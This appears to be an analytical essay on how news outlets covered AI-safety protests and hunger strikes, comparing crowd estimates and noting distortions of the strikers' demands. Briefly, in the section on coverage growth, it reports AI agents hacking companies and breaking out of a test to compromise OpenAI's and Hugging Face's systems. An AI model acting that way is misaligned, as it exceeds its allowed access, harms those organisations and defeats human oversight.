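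*From the Street to the Screen* (Wouters, 2013) reports that the local newspaper covered 6.9% of 3,065 demonstrations (about 210), the national newspaper 3.0% (about 90) and television 2.1% (about 65). The two strongest predictors of coverage were the estimated size of the crowd and whether the media were already interested in the issue. In 1991, for example, a protest about the Gulf War had a better chance of coverage than one about a subject that editors weren't following. On television, existing media interest seemed to matter more in 1991 than in 1982.

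Wouters did a similar study in Brussels, checking 4,582 protests between 2003 and 2010 against the evening news on Belgium's biggest public and commercial stations. About 11% of the protests appeared. With other factors held at their averages, a protest of fewer than 26 people had a 4.3% chance of appearing, and one of more than 5,000 had a 51% chance. Disruption, such as arrests or blocked entrances, raised the chance to 21%. A symbolic action, such as dressing in orange overalls to protest against the prison at Guantánamo Bay, raised it to 17%, and helped small protests most. Size and disruption also helped protests get a headline and more airtime, but symbolic action didn't.

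Location also affects coverage. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) found that local newspapers in Madison, Wisconsin, covered 32% of the 382 public events in a year of police records. The papers favoured events that were large, involved conflict or took place in the centre of town. Journalism students learn to look for much the same things, as well as events that are unusual or nearby.

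*From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) examines description bias, again in Washington, by coding 635 reports of demonstrations. It classes 34% as mainly about the event, 24% as mainly about the issue behind it, and 41% as a mixture. Reports tended to focus more on the event when there were arrests, violence or counter-demonstrations. Only 27% of the reports visibly favoured one side, and most of those favoured the demonstrators, contrary to what the protest paradigm predicts. A draft of the article also states that a demonstration's size has "little bearing" on whether the media report it, which is hard to reconcile with the 1996 findings from the same records and with Wouters's findings in Brussels.

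None of these studies covers AI protests, and repeating them would require a list of AI protests from a source other than the news, perhaps police permits. But the older research gives a sense of what counts as small. *Size Matters* (Biggs, 2015) points out that the median demonstration in the Washington records had about two dozen people. The National Study of Protest Events (NSPE), the first to estimate protest sizes for the whole United States, found a median of 15 people and an average of 61. By its figures, a protest of 25 people is larger than more than half of American protests, one of 200 is at about the 95th percentile, and only 1% have 500 or more. Reporters who call an AI protest tiny are comparing it with the marches they remember, which are nearly always unusually large.

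### The San Francisco march of March 2026

On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported a crowd of "nearly 200" and repeated Michaël Trazzi's claim that this was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer put the crowd at between "a few dozen and a couple hundred" and said it could have fitted comfortably into a couple of cars of a local commuter train.

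The two accounts agree at the top of Transformer's range. People also join and leave a march that has three stops, so an honest observer could have counted 40 at one moment and 200 at another. Still, the range is very wide for its size. Biggs suggests thinking about crowds in orders of magnitude, using logarithms to base ten, because rival estimates nearly always differ and what matters is whether a crowd was in the dozens, the hundreds or the thousands. His example is the Million Man March of 1995, for which the organisers claimed a million people and the US Park Police calculated 400,000:

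log₁₀(1,000,000) − log₁₀(400,000) ≈ 6.0 − 5.6 = 0.4

Taking "a few dozen" as 36, the gap for the San Francisco march is larger:

log₁₀(200) − log₁₀(36) ≈ 2.30 − 1.56 = 0.74

The dispute over the size of the Million Man March was so bitter that Congress stopped federal police from estimating crowds. Nobody seems to have disputed the estimates for the San Francisco protest, though they were proportionally further apart. A careful count uses the crowd's area and density, but few editors would pay for one at a protest this small. They mostly rely on organisers, who tend to exaggerate, or on the impressions of police and reporters, who are often unsympathetic. An outlet's choice of estimate can reflect its politics. Leon Mann found in 1974 that newspapers with pro-war editorial policies had printed lower estimates of anti-war crowds than newspapers that opposed the war.

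According to Transformer, pictures in AI-generated coverage of the march showed a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Transformer's own reporter saw a thin crowd of mostly men, nearly all white and "very earnest", with signs few passers-by could have understood. One read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a curse on the chips that train AI models. Another used the words "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", from the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023.

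The fake scene exaggerated the turnout and misrepresented the marchers and their cause. Someone who saw only the picture would have thought that many San Franciscans were angry about losing their jobs. The real marchers feared extinction and wanted companies to promise a pause. The inflated crowd advertised a different protest from the one the organisers held, and anyone who finds out about the fake has a reason to doubt genuine photographs of later marches.

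The written reports had smaller faults. Futurism wrote in its first paragraph that the protesters were calling for "a complete stop to AI development", and never mentioned that they wanted each company to promise to stop only if its rivals did too. It also took its description of who attended from another outlet, FirstPost, and quoted what Trazzi had told local reporters. Such copying is common and usually harmless, but it means that several articles giving the same turnout may rely on one person's guess. Transformer dwelt on the marchers' sex, race and odd signs, a habit that critics of protest coverage have complained about. But its article argued that the movement needs a broader membership, so who turned up was relevant.

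### The march during Dreamforce

Six months later, the same campaign timed a march to coincide with Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. On Thursday 17 September, protesters walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's office, next to the conference, and then to City Hall, where they called for an emergency declaration over AI. The headline of Torrez's local television report gave only the name of the rally and its location.

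The New York Post gave the turnout as "a few dozen" and noted in the same sentence that Dreamforce had drawn more than 40,000 people that week. Pointing out low turnout is one of the devices on McLeod and Hertog's list. The comparison is also lopsided, because Dreamforce is a trade event that runs for days and employers pay for many people to attend. But the Post took the risk more seriously than it took the protesters. It wrote of "rising alarm about creepy incidents involving rogue agents" and of technology executives who had shrugged the alarm off.

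Leslie Eastman then quoted the Post's report in a harsher piece for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. Nine days after the march, Welborn (2026) excerpted her piece for another conservative site, Hot Air, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Eastman described "a small but vocal contingent" and compared its warnings to other "mass hysteria events" that she blamed on the left and its friends in the media. She put the march on Friday, but it was on Thursday according to the Post passage she quoted.

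Eastman's more serious charge is that the march was "manufactured". Her evidence in Hot Air's excerpt is that the protesters had custom T-shirts and a "carefully curated message", which to her suggested "something other than a grassroots movement". This is weak evidence, because any club can order T-shirts, and campaigners who want reporters to quote them correctly will agree on a message beforehand. A better case would start with funding. The Future of Life Institute openly funds PauseAI, for example, and Trazzi has been through a fellowship for people who make videos about AI. But this would only establish that the movement has backers, as most lasting movements do. To show that somebody manufactured the march, Eastman would need evidence that marchers were paid to be there or didn't believe what their signs said. The turnout of a few dozen people also makes her charge less plausible.

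The charge points to a real difficulty for protesters. Wouters cites research by Sarah Sobieraj, who interviewed journalists and activists at American presidential conventions and concluded that reporters want activists to seem like authentic amateurs, and lose interest in those who sound professional. In Brussels, however, the better-organised groups were more likely to get on television. PauseAI's playbook and approved typefaces may therefore help it into the news but also give a hostile writer material for criticism. The same autumn, Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* described "growing grassroots movements" of scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Both writers were covering opposition to AI, and each selected people who fitted their own description of it.

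### The larger protests of autumn 2026

By the time of the Dreamforce march, AI had become a much bigger story. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The same day, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. It also reported that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023: the organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now runs the group.

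PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) led with Hubinger's number, and its full headline described the protesters as taking a "scientists' warning" to the prime minister. Foot gave the number too, but wrote that the danger was "by the end of the decade", which shortens Hubinger's timeframe from ten years to about four. This is description bias in a friendly article, and it makes the protesters' case sound more urgent than Hubinger did.

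The walkout of 20 October was the first of the autumn's protests intended to be nationwide in the United States. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organisations, among them the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, and invited comparison with 12 June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In Biggs's figures for 1960 to 1995, American demonstrations drew the most people in 1982. The AI walkout was much smaller, at least in San Francisco, where KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. KQED also reported that others were protesting in 50 cities and on college campuses. Fifty crowds of that size would total about 1,200 people, but turnout elsewhere may have been very different.

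It is also unclear whether to count the walkout as one protest or 50. Biggs notes that one widely used American dataset treats vigils held in 21 cities on the same day as a single event. PauseAI's protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 pose the same problem. Biggs solves it by counting people instead of events, which gives the same total either way. Doing this for AI protests would require turnout figures from every site, which small groups rarely publish.

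PauseAI's London march on Saturday 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, was probably the largest AI safety protest up to then. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported about a thousand marchers, most of them young, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gave around 1,000, but the same sentence repeated PauseAI's description of the march as its largest rally yet, so the number may have come from the organisers too. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported only "hundreds" in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (Albanian for "the risk of human extinction"). A crowd of 900 would fit both descriptions, but Biggs recommends reading "hundreds" as 300 when coding newspaper reports, and by that rule the estimates differ by a factor of more than three.

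Two weeks later, on 5 December, the March Against the Machines took the same route. Pull The Plug, a British campaign for democratic control of AI, organised it with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull The Plug had billed it as a "major national demonstration" and offered buses. Mills reported hundreds of marchers, led by giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and no arrests by mid-afternoon. In India, Kumar's *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (2026; roughly, "People take to the streets saying no to AI") called it a huge protest. This was not mainly an AI safety march. Pull The Plug's complaints were about misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised groups. Its announcement didn't mention extinction, although one placard Mills quoted read "Stop AI before it stops us".

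The table below is a sample of coverage found by searching, not a complete count. A dash marks a figure missing from the sample.

| Date | Place | Organisers' figure | Outlets' figures | Kinds of outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot: 2, as Miller recalled | Local weekly, three years later |
| 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind (mock trial) | More than 100 expected | – | Local weekly |
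| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | More than 300 | Anadolu: more than 300; Future Humanism: 500 | News agency, nine months later; AI website |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | "Biggest" in the US | Futurism: nearly 200; Transformer: a few dozen to a couple of hundred | Technology site; AI policy publication |
| 15 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | – | – | Local weekly; popular news site |
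| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, during Dreamforce | – | New York Post, as quoted by Welborn: a few dozen | Local television; tabloid; two conservative blogs |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI (one of about 50 walkout sites) | – | KQED: about two dozen | Public radio |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | "Largest" so far | CiudadCCS and Mills: about 1,000; Anadolu: hundreds | Venezuelan newspaper; AI news site; Turkish news agency |
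| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | "Major national demonstration" (beforehand) | Mills: hundreds; Kumar: "huge" | AI news site; Telugu-language news site |

PauseAI gave the lowest estimate of the crowd at the February march, although organisers usually exaggerate. The figure of 500 came from an outside website.

### Did coverage grow with the crowds?

PauseAI's London protests grew from two people to about a thousand in three years, but coverage in this sample did not grow as fast. Four outlets covered the few dozen people who marched during Dreamforce, while three covered the thousand or so who marched in London in November. The sample is too small to establish a trend, and the count of four overstates interest in the Dreamforce march, since Legal Insurrection was commenting on the Post's report and Hot Air was excerpting Legal Insurrection. Even so, the sample gives little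 support to the idea that bigger crowds drew more reporters.

How much AI was already in the news probably mattered more, as McCarthy and colleagues would have predicted. The September protests came within days of the warnings from Hubinger and Coxon and after reports of AI agents hacking companies. Miller thought the news had made the difference, which would mean that PauseAI gained more from Coxon's warning than from any of its marches. He told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

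The kind of coverage changed as well, though not everywhere. Futurism and Transformer treated the March protesters partly as a curiosity, with a record to claim and private jokes on their signs. In November, Anadolu gave most of its report to three marchers explaining why they were afraid. One of them, Chris, 33, admitted that the argument sounded like science fiction, then described how an AI that didn't share human values might wipe people out in pursuit of more power. The report also cited a July incident in which AI agents broke out of a test and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and a warning from a United Nations scientific panel. In Smith and colleagues' terms, the report was mainly about the issue. KQED likewise explained in its first sentence that the walkout was meant to give the public and Congress time to set rules.

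Further away, novelty still made the protest newsworthy. Kumar opened by saying that people in London had come out against AI while the whole world was running towards it. Readers in India could easily conclude that opposition to AI was peculiar to Britain, even though a walkout had taken place across about 50 American cities and campuses six weeks earlier.

### Too much attention, or the wrong measure?

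A sceptical editor could argue that AI protests get far more attention than they deserve. They are odd, they often take place near technology reporters' offices, and they feature robots and giant heads. In Brussels, a protest of fewer than 26 people had about a 1 in 23 chance of reaching the evening news, yet the two dozen people who protested outside OpenAI in October got a full report with photographs from the main public broadcaster in the area. Hunger strikes are the extreme case, since one person can make international news.

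Small protests have drawn heavy coverage before. In the spring of 2020, Americans held 245 demonstrations against pandemic lockdowns, which drew fewer than 50,000 people in total, or about 200 each. A single day of protest against the detention of immigrants had drawn more than 100,000 the year before. The journalist Mathis (2020) reported that researchers called the coverage of the lockdown protests "massive" and "out of proportion". He wasn't surprised by it, because the protesters were doing something new, their protests involved conflict, and they disagreed with most of the public. The first two reasons also apply to AI protesters. The third is more doubtful, because much of the public is also uneasy about AI.

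But the sample behind this argument leaves out any AI protest that no outlet reported, and there may be many. Only one outlet came to Wynd Kaufmyn's press conference at San Francisco's City Hall. If most small AI protests get that little attention, reporters may be ignoring them at the usual rate, and the famous ones would be the few that happened to have a chained door or a celebrity. Closeness to technology reporters also doesn't explain why a march in London made the news in Caracas.

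Protesters can answer that turnout is the wrong measure. In the NBC News poll that Transformer cites, American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. People who worry about AI may still stay at home if they lack a free day, a nearby protest or confidence that marching will help. PauseAI's own numbers fit this. If at least 20,000 people signed up in September and about 1,000 marched in November, at most about one in twenty of the new supporters marched.

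Polls measure worry about AI in general, but most of these protesters have a particular worry. In a 2025 Seismic poll that Transformer also cites, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A reporter who used the NBC poll to suggest that millions of people supported a march about extinction would repeat the mistake in the fake picture with the jobs banner. The ranking may have changed since the Seismic poll, because warnings from inside the companies reached a far larger audience in September 2026.

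Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer in the spring that talk of extinction was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up". He expected jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw crowds instead. The autumn's protests have not supported his prediction so far. In San Francisco, a coalition backed by unions and environmental groups brought two dozen people to OpenAI. In London, at least hundreds joined a PauseAI march whose participants talked to Anadolu about human extinction, and Pull The Plug's broader march a fortnight later also drew hundreds. The cities and dates differ too much for a fair test, and a walkout on a Tuesday is harder to join than a march on a Saturday. But organisers announce a record after nearly every march, so they clearly think turnout matters, and reporters can fairly judge them on it.

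## How were the hunger strikes reported?

A hunger strike needs only one person, which suits a movement that has trouble drawing crowds. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London in support, and Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Neither company met the men's demands, but reporters visited or phoned within days.

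### From forum posts to the British press

The strikers published the first accounts themselves. Reichstadter posted a statement on X and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, explaining his fast and giving his name, location and demands. Remmelt (2025) copied Trazzi's very similar statement to LessWrong on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. A reporter could write a story from either statement without visiting the strikers.

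Futurism published what seems to have been the first press report on the third day of Reichstadter's fast. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, Wilkins openly sided with Reichstadter and presented him as proof that some people are still immune to the tech industry's charms. But Wilkins also undercut him by writing that scholars think AGI is probably decades away, if it ever comes, and that companies talk about a race towards it to keep investors interested and scare regulators. Reichstadter was fasting because he thinks the race is real. The article then gave several paragraphs to Kim Crawley, who founded a separate group called StopGenAI, and described the threat she sees as "existential". Her complaint was that AI companies want to stop paying people for their work, so a reader could easily have thought that Reichstadter was also protesting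 about jobs.

Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) followed on about 8 September. Its reporter spoke to Reichstadter and Trazzi, and opened with the "desperation" of people trying to stop AI. The summary at the top said that both men were demanding a halt to AI development. Much further down, Trazzi explained that he wanted DeepMind to stop only if the other leading companies did too. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind replied in time, so for Anthropic's side the article used remarks that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in May about AI and white-collar jobs.

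Outlets in San Francisco could send a reporter to the scene. The headline of SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* contrasted one man with a very rich company. The report described him "hunched in a rollator", a wheeled walking frame with a seat, drinking water that a construction worker had given him. SFGATE also explained more of his thinking than most outlets did. Besides biological weapons, it covered his worry that AI could gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and use up resources that humans need to survive.

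The San Francisco Standard's reporter went to Anthropic's office on a Friday afternoon, when Reichstadter was expecting a video call with Trazzi. Reichstadter said that Trazzi had suspended his fast, and the reporter found Trazzi's announcement on X. The next morning, the paper listened in as Reichstadter and Sheremet encouraged each other by video. Reichstadter told the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people lived there, and proposed looking for ten people of integrity at Anthropic. The scene shows his religious and moral seriousness better than any quotation about AGI, but it doesn't explain why AI might be dangerous.

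Larger and more distant outlets covered the strikes later. The Verge's headline, "The hunger strike to end AI", overstated the demand, since Reichstadter had told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems". The Telegraph's headline, as quoted in Murrell's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), was "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". The article itself, by Matthew Field, was much less dismissive. Field pointed out that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and that their industry had since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in new models. That is close to the strikers' own complaint. Murrell, writing for a technology blog, repeated Field's passage, then said that "experts are skeptical" without naming any, and suggested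 that job losses and surveillance were perhaps the real reasons to protest.

Some later coverage involved no reporting. Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind* put "Literally Starving Themselves" in its full headline and asked readers to imagine being that terrified of AI. The site carries a notice that it uses AI to help shape its articles.

### Four treatments compared

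The articles differ most in how much they tell readers about the striker's physical condition, his life and his reasons for striking. Four of them cover most of the range. *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* is a first-person essay that Business Insider compiled from a conversation with Trazzi on the fourth day of his strike. Wilkins interviewed Reichstadter for Futurism's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. The San Francisco Standard's piece is a local news report. UnHerd published Morgan's (2026) portrait in February, five months after the strike began.

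| | Trazzi's essay | Wilkins, day nine | The San Francisco Standard | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI in 2019, which Trazzi thinks was not very dangerous | AGI as a "polarizing topic" | Three men trying to get AI companies' attention | Reichstadter arriving alone with a folding chair |
| Words for the striker | Former AI safety researcher | Activist and organiser | Activist; former AI researcher (Trazzi) | Activist, father of two |
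| Body | Nothing beyond the day count | A short passage on how he is holding up | Several details, including Trazzi's fainting | "Almost frail" |
| Biography | Studies, research job, films | Arrest at OpenAI, earlier fast | Earlier fast | Long: climate and abortion protests, the split from Stop AI |
| Argument | Most of the essay | About half, mainly in quotations | A few quotations | A long explanation in Morgan's own words |
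| Outside expert | None | None | None interviewed; cites Geoffrey Hinton | None interviewed; cites Stuart Russell and others |
| Company's side | None | Old statements by Anthropic's leaders | No public response; a line on its safety research | No response |

Trazzi's essay has the most personal format but contains the least about hunger. He says present models can't directly cause a catastrophe, but he fears recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which he thinks is more likely than not to happen before 2030. His concession about present models makes his position easier to understand and harder to ridicule, and an ordinary news report would probably have cut it. A weakness of the format is that nobody in the essay questions him.

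Trazzi's demand also changed as it was shortened. His original statement asked Hassabis to say that DeepMind would halt the *development* of frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do so. In the essay, he asks for a promise not to *release* another one, on the same condition. Business Insider's summary above the essay dropped the condition and said he was urging Hassabis to halt new releases. The change from development to release, which Trazzi seems to have made himself, matters because a company could keep a promise about releases and still train stronger models in private. The danger he describes, AI that automates AI research, could arise inside such a company.

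The San Francisco Standard made the opposite mistake with the other striker, writing that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused as well. Reichstadter's demand had no such condition. He wanted Anthropic to stop and to do what it could to end the race, and if Amodei refused, he wanted Amodei to explain why in person. Most of the outlets that interviewed him reported the request for a meeting, but Business Insider's news report left it out. The omission is important because Reichstadter looks less reasonable if his only reported demand is that a company worth $183 billion give up its main business.

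Morgan gives the fullest account of the ideas and of Reichstadter's life, including a hike with him in the Berkeley Hills. But the opening scene is somewhat suspect. Morgan describes him as seeming "almost frail" in the shadow of the building on the first day of the fast, when he had barely started fasting. Morgan first contacted him months later, so the description presumably comes from photographs. It sets up a story of a weak man facing a strong company, which is a fair way to see the strike, but it doesn't show the effects of fasting.

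None of the reporters on the four articles asked an independent expert whether the strikers' fears were justified. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), an Epoch Times report, did quote a doubter, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought that AI at the time didn't work very well. But the quotation came from an interview with a different magazine, and Marcus was not responding to Reichstadter. Readers had only the men's sincerity and old quotations from other people to help them judge whether the strikers might be right.

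### What the outlets disagreed about

Several basic facts vary from one report to the next. The outlets agree that Reichstadter was 45, but not on when he began his hunger strike. The San Francisco Standard and Morgan both have him setting up outside Anthropic on 1 September. SFGATE described a Tuesday, which must have been 9 September, as his eighth day, which would make 2 September the first. Zhou dated Reichstadter's letter to Amodei to 2 September, and two other outlets say he delivered it on the first day of the protest. Monday 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, so he may have started counting that day and found people at work only on the Tuesday.

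Business Insider reported that the letter reached Amodei's desk, while The San Francisco Standard reported that it went to a security guard in the lobby. Business Insider said Reichstadter's earlier fast over climate change lasted 15 days, and the Standard said 14. Zhou wrote that he moved to San Francisco in 2022, but Morgan wrote that he moved in 2024. The later date seems more likely, because he spent part of 2022 protesting in Miami and Washington.

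Readers have to work out the length of Trazzi's fast themselves. Business Insider reported that he was on his third day when it interviewed him, which suggests he started on about 5 September, and he announced the end on Thursday 11 September. That makes six or seven days, depending on how one counts the first and last.

Most of these differences are trivial, and probably arose because reporters took dates and durations from the strikers and had no easy way to check them. But one mistake affected how readers understood the protest. Wilkins reported that Reichstadter was fasting as part of Stop AI, and Business Insider introduced him as its founder and quoted the group's description of itself. Morgan reports that he had left Stop AI in August, amid internal disputes, before the fast began. If so, readers mistook one man's decision for an organisation's plan. Futurism's second report still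 credited its photograph to Stop AI, so the group may not have made the separation very clear either.

### Could a hunger strike win useful coverage?

During the London strike, Mikhail Samin, who also works on AI risk, argued with Trazzi online about whether it could do any good. Samin thought a hunger strike can be very powerful if the demand is just, the strategy is wise, supporters are ready to help, and the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought these strikes didn't meet those conditions, because AI companies would not change course for a few outsiders and American media rarely give hunger strikes wide coverage. He accused the strikers of "vibe-protesting", meaning acting on a feeling of powerlessness without a plan.

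Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mainly to Reichstadter. He said that Hassabis could plausibly meet his own, Trazzi's, demand, given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and that he had never called Hassabis a villain. He added that Business Insider had already published two pieces and that he had given three more interviews in the previous 24 hours.

Samin replied that a hunger strike makes its target look like a villain whatever the striker says, because someone is visibly suffering while the target does nothing. He also thought the conditional promise was worth little in practice, since the other companies would never all agree to stop unless the US government made them. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone instead. Another participant thought Samin had missed the point of the demand. DeepMind could more easily make a promise that required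 almost nothing of it, and getting that promise would have been a great publicity success for the people who want a pause.

Samin said that coverage that went viral in the United States "with a good message" would change his mind at least somewhat. Another participant in the thread promised to remind them both in December to look back at the exchange.

Trazzi was closer to being right about the amount of coverage. Several American outlets wrote about the strikes, including The Verge, and in Britain so did The Telegraph and, by Trazzi's account, Sky News. It is harder to say whether any of the coverage went viral without audience figures. Readers of Trazzi's essay got his argument and his condition, but people who read only the headlines learned only that some men were starving themselves to end AI. Hassabis never made the promise. Google DeepMind sent The Verge a statement, though Morgan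 later wrote that neither company had responded.

Samin's worry about villains also seems more justified for San Francisco than for London. Murrell quoted Reichstadter as saying of AI companies, "they're trying to kill you and your family". When Reichstadter ended his fast, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race. Trazzi said nothing comparable in the Business Insider pieces, and the charge in Field's Telegraph passage was that technology leaders were inconsistent, which is milder and easier to document.

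Trazzi replied to the question with a 22-minute documentary about the strike, released in 2026, which he called the best follow-up he could offer Samin. He said that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. Because Trazzi chose the film's evidence himself, it can't settle the argument, but it let him present his case at greater length than any news report had. He could also point to the San Francisco march of March 2026, which he helped organise. Futurism's report on the march opened by recalling a "daring hunger strike" that had failed to pause the development of Anthropic's AI. Almost every protest fails by that standard, and the strike may still have helped Trazzi find people to march with.

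Another critic argued online that Reichstadter's fast would mostly impress people who already agreed with it and would encourage some of them to harm themselves for the same attention. The second prediction soon came true. Trazzi was fasting within days, Sheremet followed, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who visited Reichstadter, told The San Francisco Standard that she might start too. It's not clear that the press was responsible, since the strikers were following one another on X. But reporters covering a fast have to consider that some readers will see it as an example to copy, which is not true of most protest stories.

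### What earlier hunger strikes suggest

Research on older hunger strikes helps to explain why reporters came and why the companies could wait. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) covers hunger strikes around the world between 1906 and 2004. Most were small and brief, and they were relatively successful against governments. They appealed to people with little power and few other political openings, and they worked partly by mobilising third parties. The study links this to political scientist Gene Sharp's idea of "political jiu-jitsu", in which an opponent's strength turns against it because its treatment of peaceful people shocks bystanders.

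The AI strikers had bystanders, but they were not striking against a government. A state that holds a hunger striker in prison is responsible for keeping him alive, and it has to answer for the decision if it force-feeds him or lets him die. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on the pavement who could go home at any time. It could say nothing and lose little, especially if few of its customers heard of him.

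The best-studied case in the British and Irish press is the 1981 strike by republican prisoners in Northern Ireland, in which ten men died. Of the three newspapers compared in O Maolchatha's *Accounting for death* (1990), the Times of London stayed closest to the British government's account and portrayed the strike as a propaganda exercise. The New York Times gave the prisoners' claims less credence than the Irish Times did, but still treated the conflict as political. The Sun called Bobby Sands "a common criminal" a few days before he died, according to the Irish Times' *'The hunger strike terrorists'*. Yet the strike brought a limited Irish voice into British coverage and drew attention away from the IRA's bombing campaign in England.

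In 1981 the government told reporters that the strikers were criminals and the issue was law and order, while in 2025 the AI companies said almost nothing. Reporters who wanted the companies' side used older material, such as interviews in which Amodei warned about jobs, or the 2023 statement on extinction that he, Altman and Hassabis had all signed. Much of this material supported the strikers. By saying so little, the companies avoided a public argument with a man on hunger strike, but their leaders seemed to partly agree with him.

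Some hunger strikes get little press coverage. In *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes*, Cammaerts (2025) searched a newspaper archive for coverage of activists refusing food in British prisons while awaiting trial. Eight were on hunger strike when he wrote, and two others had recently stopped. He found 12 mentions of the strike in mainstream British newspapers between 20 October and 10 December. Four were in The Guardian, and none were in The Times, The Sun, the Daily Express or the Financial Times. A search of a British broadcast archive found nothing. Cammaerts contrasts this with the "copious" coverage of the 1981 Irish hunger strike and with the popular press before the First World War, which reported the suffragettes' hunger strikes with what the historian David Vessey called a "mixture of fascination and hostility".

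Cammaerts concludes that the silence was a deliberate editorial choice, but his count of newspaper coverage can't establish the reason for it. Limited access to the prisoners is one plausible reason. They couldn't be photographed beside a sign or take a reporter's call at short notice, while Reichstadter sat in a busy street and put up a new number every day. Editors may also have been wary of a group that the government had banned. Both reasons would make the AI strikes easier to cover, but not more important. A fair comparison would require the same search of the same newspapers for Trazzi and Sheremet, and nobody seems to have published one.

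The older cases also suggest that relying on this kind of attention can be dangerous. The 1981 strike stayed in the news for months, partly because men kept dying. Cammaerts ends by asking whether British media would notice the prisoners only when one of them died. If editors wait for a collapse before they report a fast, strikers have a reason to go on longer than they should.

### The strikes of 2026

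Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. Two months later, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at Anthropic, where Reichstadter had fasted the year before. Callender posted daily updates on X from 23 November, so anyone could work out which day of the strike he had reached, but several outlets reported it incorrectly.

On 27 November, the fifth day of Callender's hunger strike, Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, reported for the computer site Tom's Hardware that he was on his third. TechSpot also put "third day" in a headline that day, apparently because it was working from an update Callender had posted on his third day. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, credited Tom's Hardware with spotting the story but looked at Callender's posts and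 correctly told Gizmodo's readers that it was day five. The following evening, the Ukrainian site InternetUA still reported that it was the third day, in *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) (roughly, "Activist on third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks"). InternetUA had taken the story from another Ukrainian site, which credited an outlet called 88Z AI that TechSpot had also linked to.

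A wrong day count does little harm by itself, but it is a sign that nobody had checked. Callender's remark that it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days" changed much more as it passed from outlet to outlet. Ferreira's headline turned it into a threat to go on for that long. TechSpot wrote that he could go without food for 40 days or more, which sounds like a claim about endurance. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that he didn't want to take more radical action lasting over 40 days, to spare the company bad publicity.

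Callender's demands were also harder to summarise than Trazzi's single sentence. TechSpot did it best, explaining that any one of eight conditions would end the fast and going through them. Some depended on Anthropic, such as the product warning, or halting all its AI work and putting at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Others depended on governments, such as an executive order against recursive self-improvement. The rest included a breakdown of civil infrastructure for more than 72 hours and a decline in his health beyond limits he had set. TechSpot said these two "both sound pretty sensible". Davis listed several of the same items as things Callender wanted but didn't explain that one would be enough, which made him seem to be asking for far more than he was.

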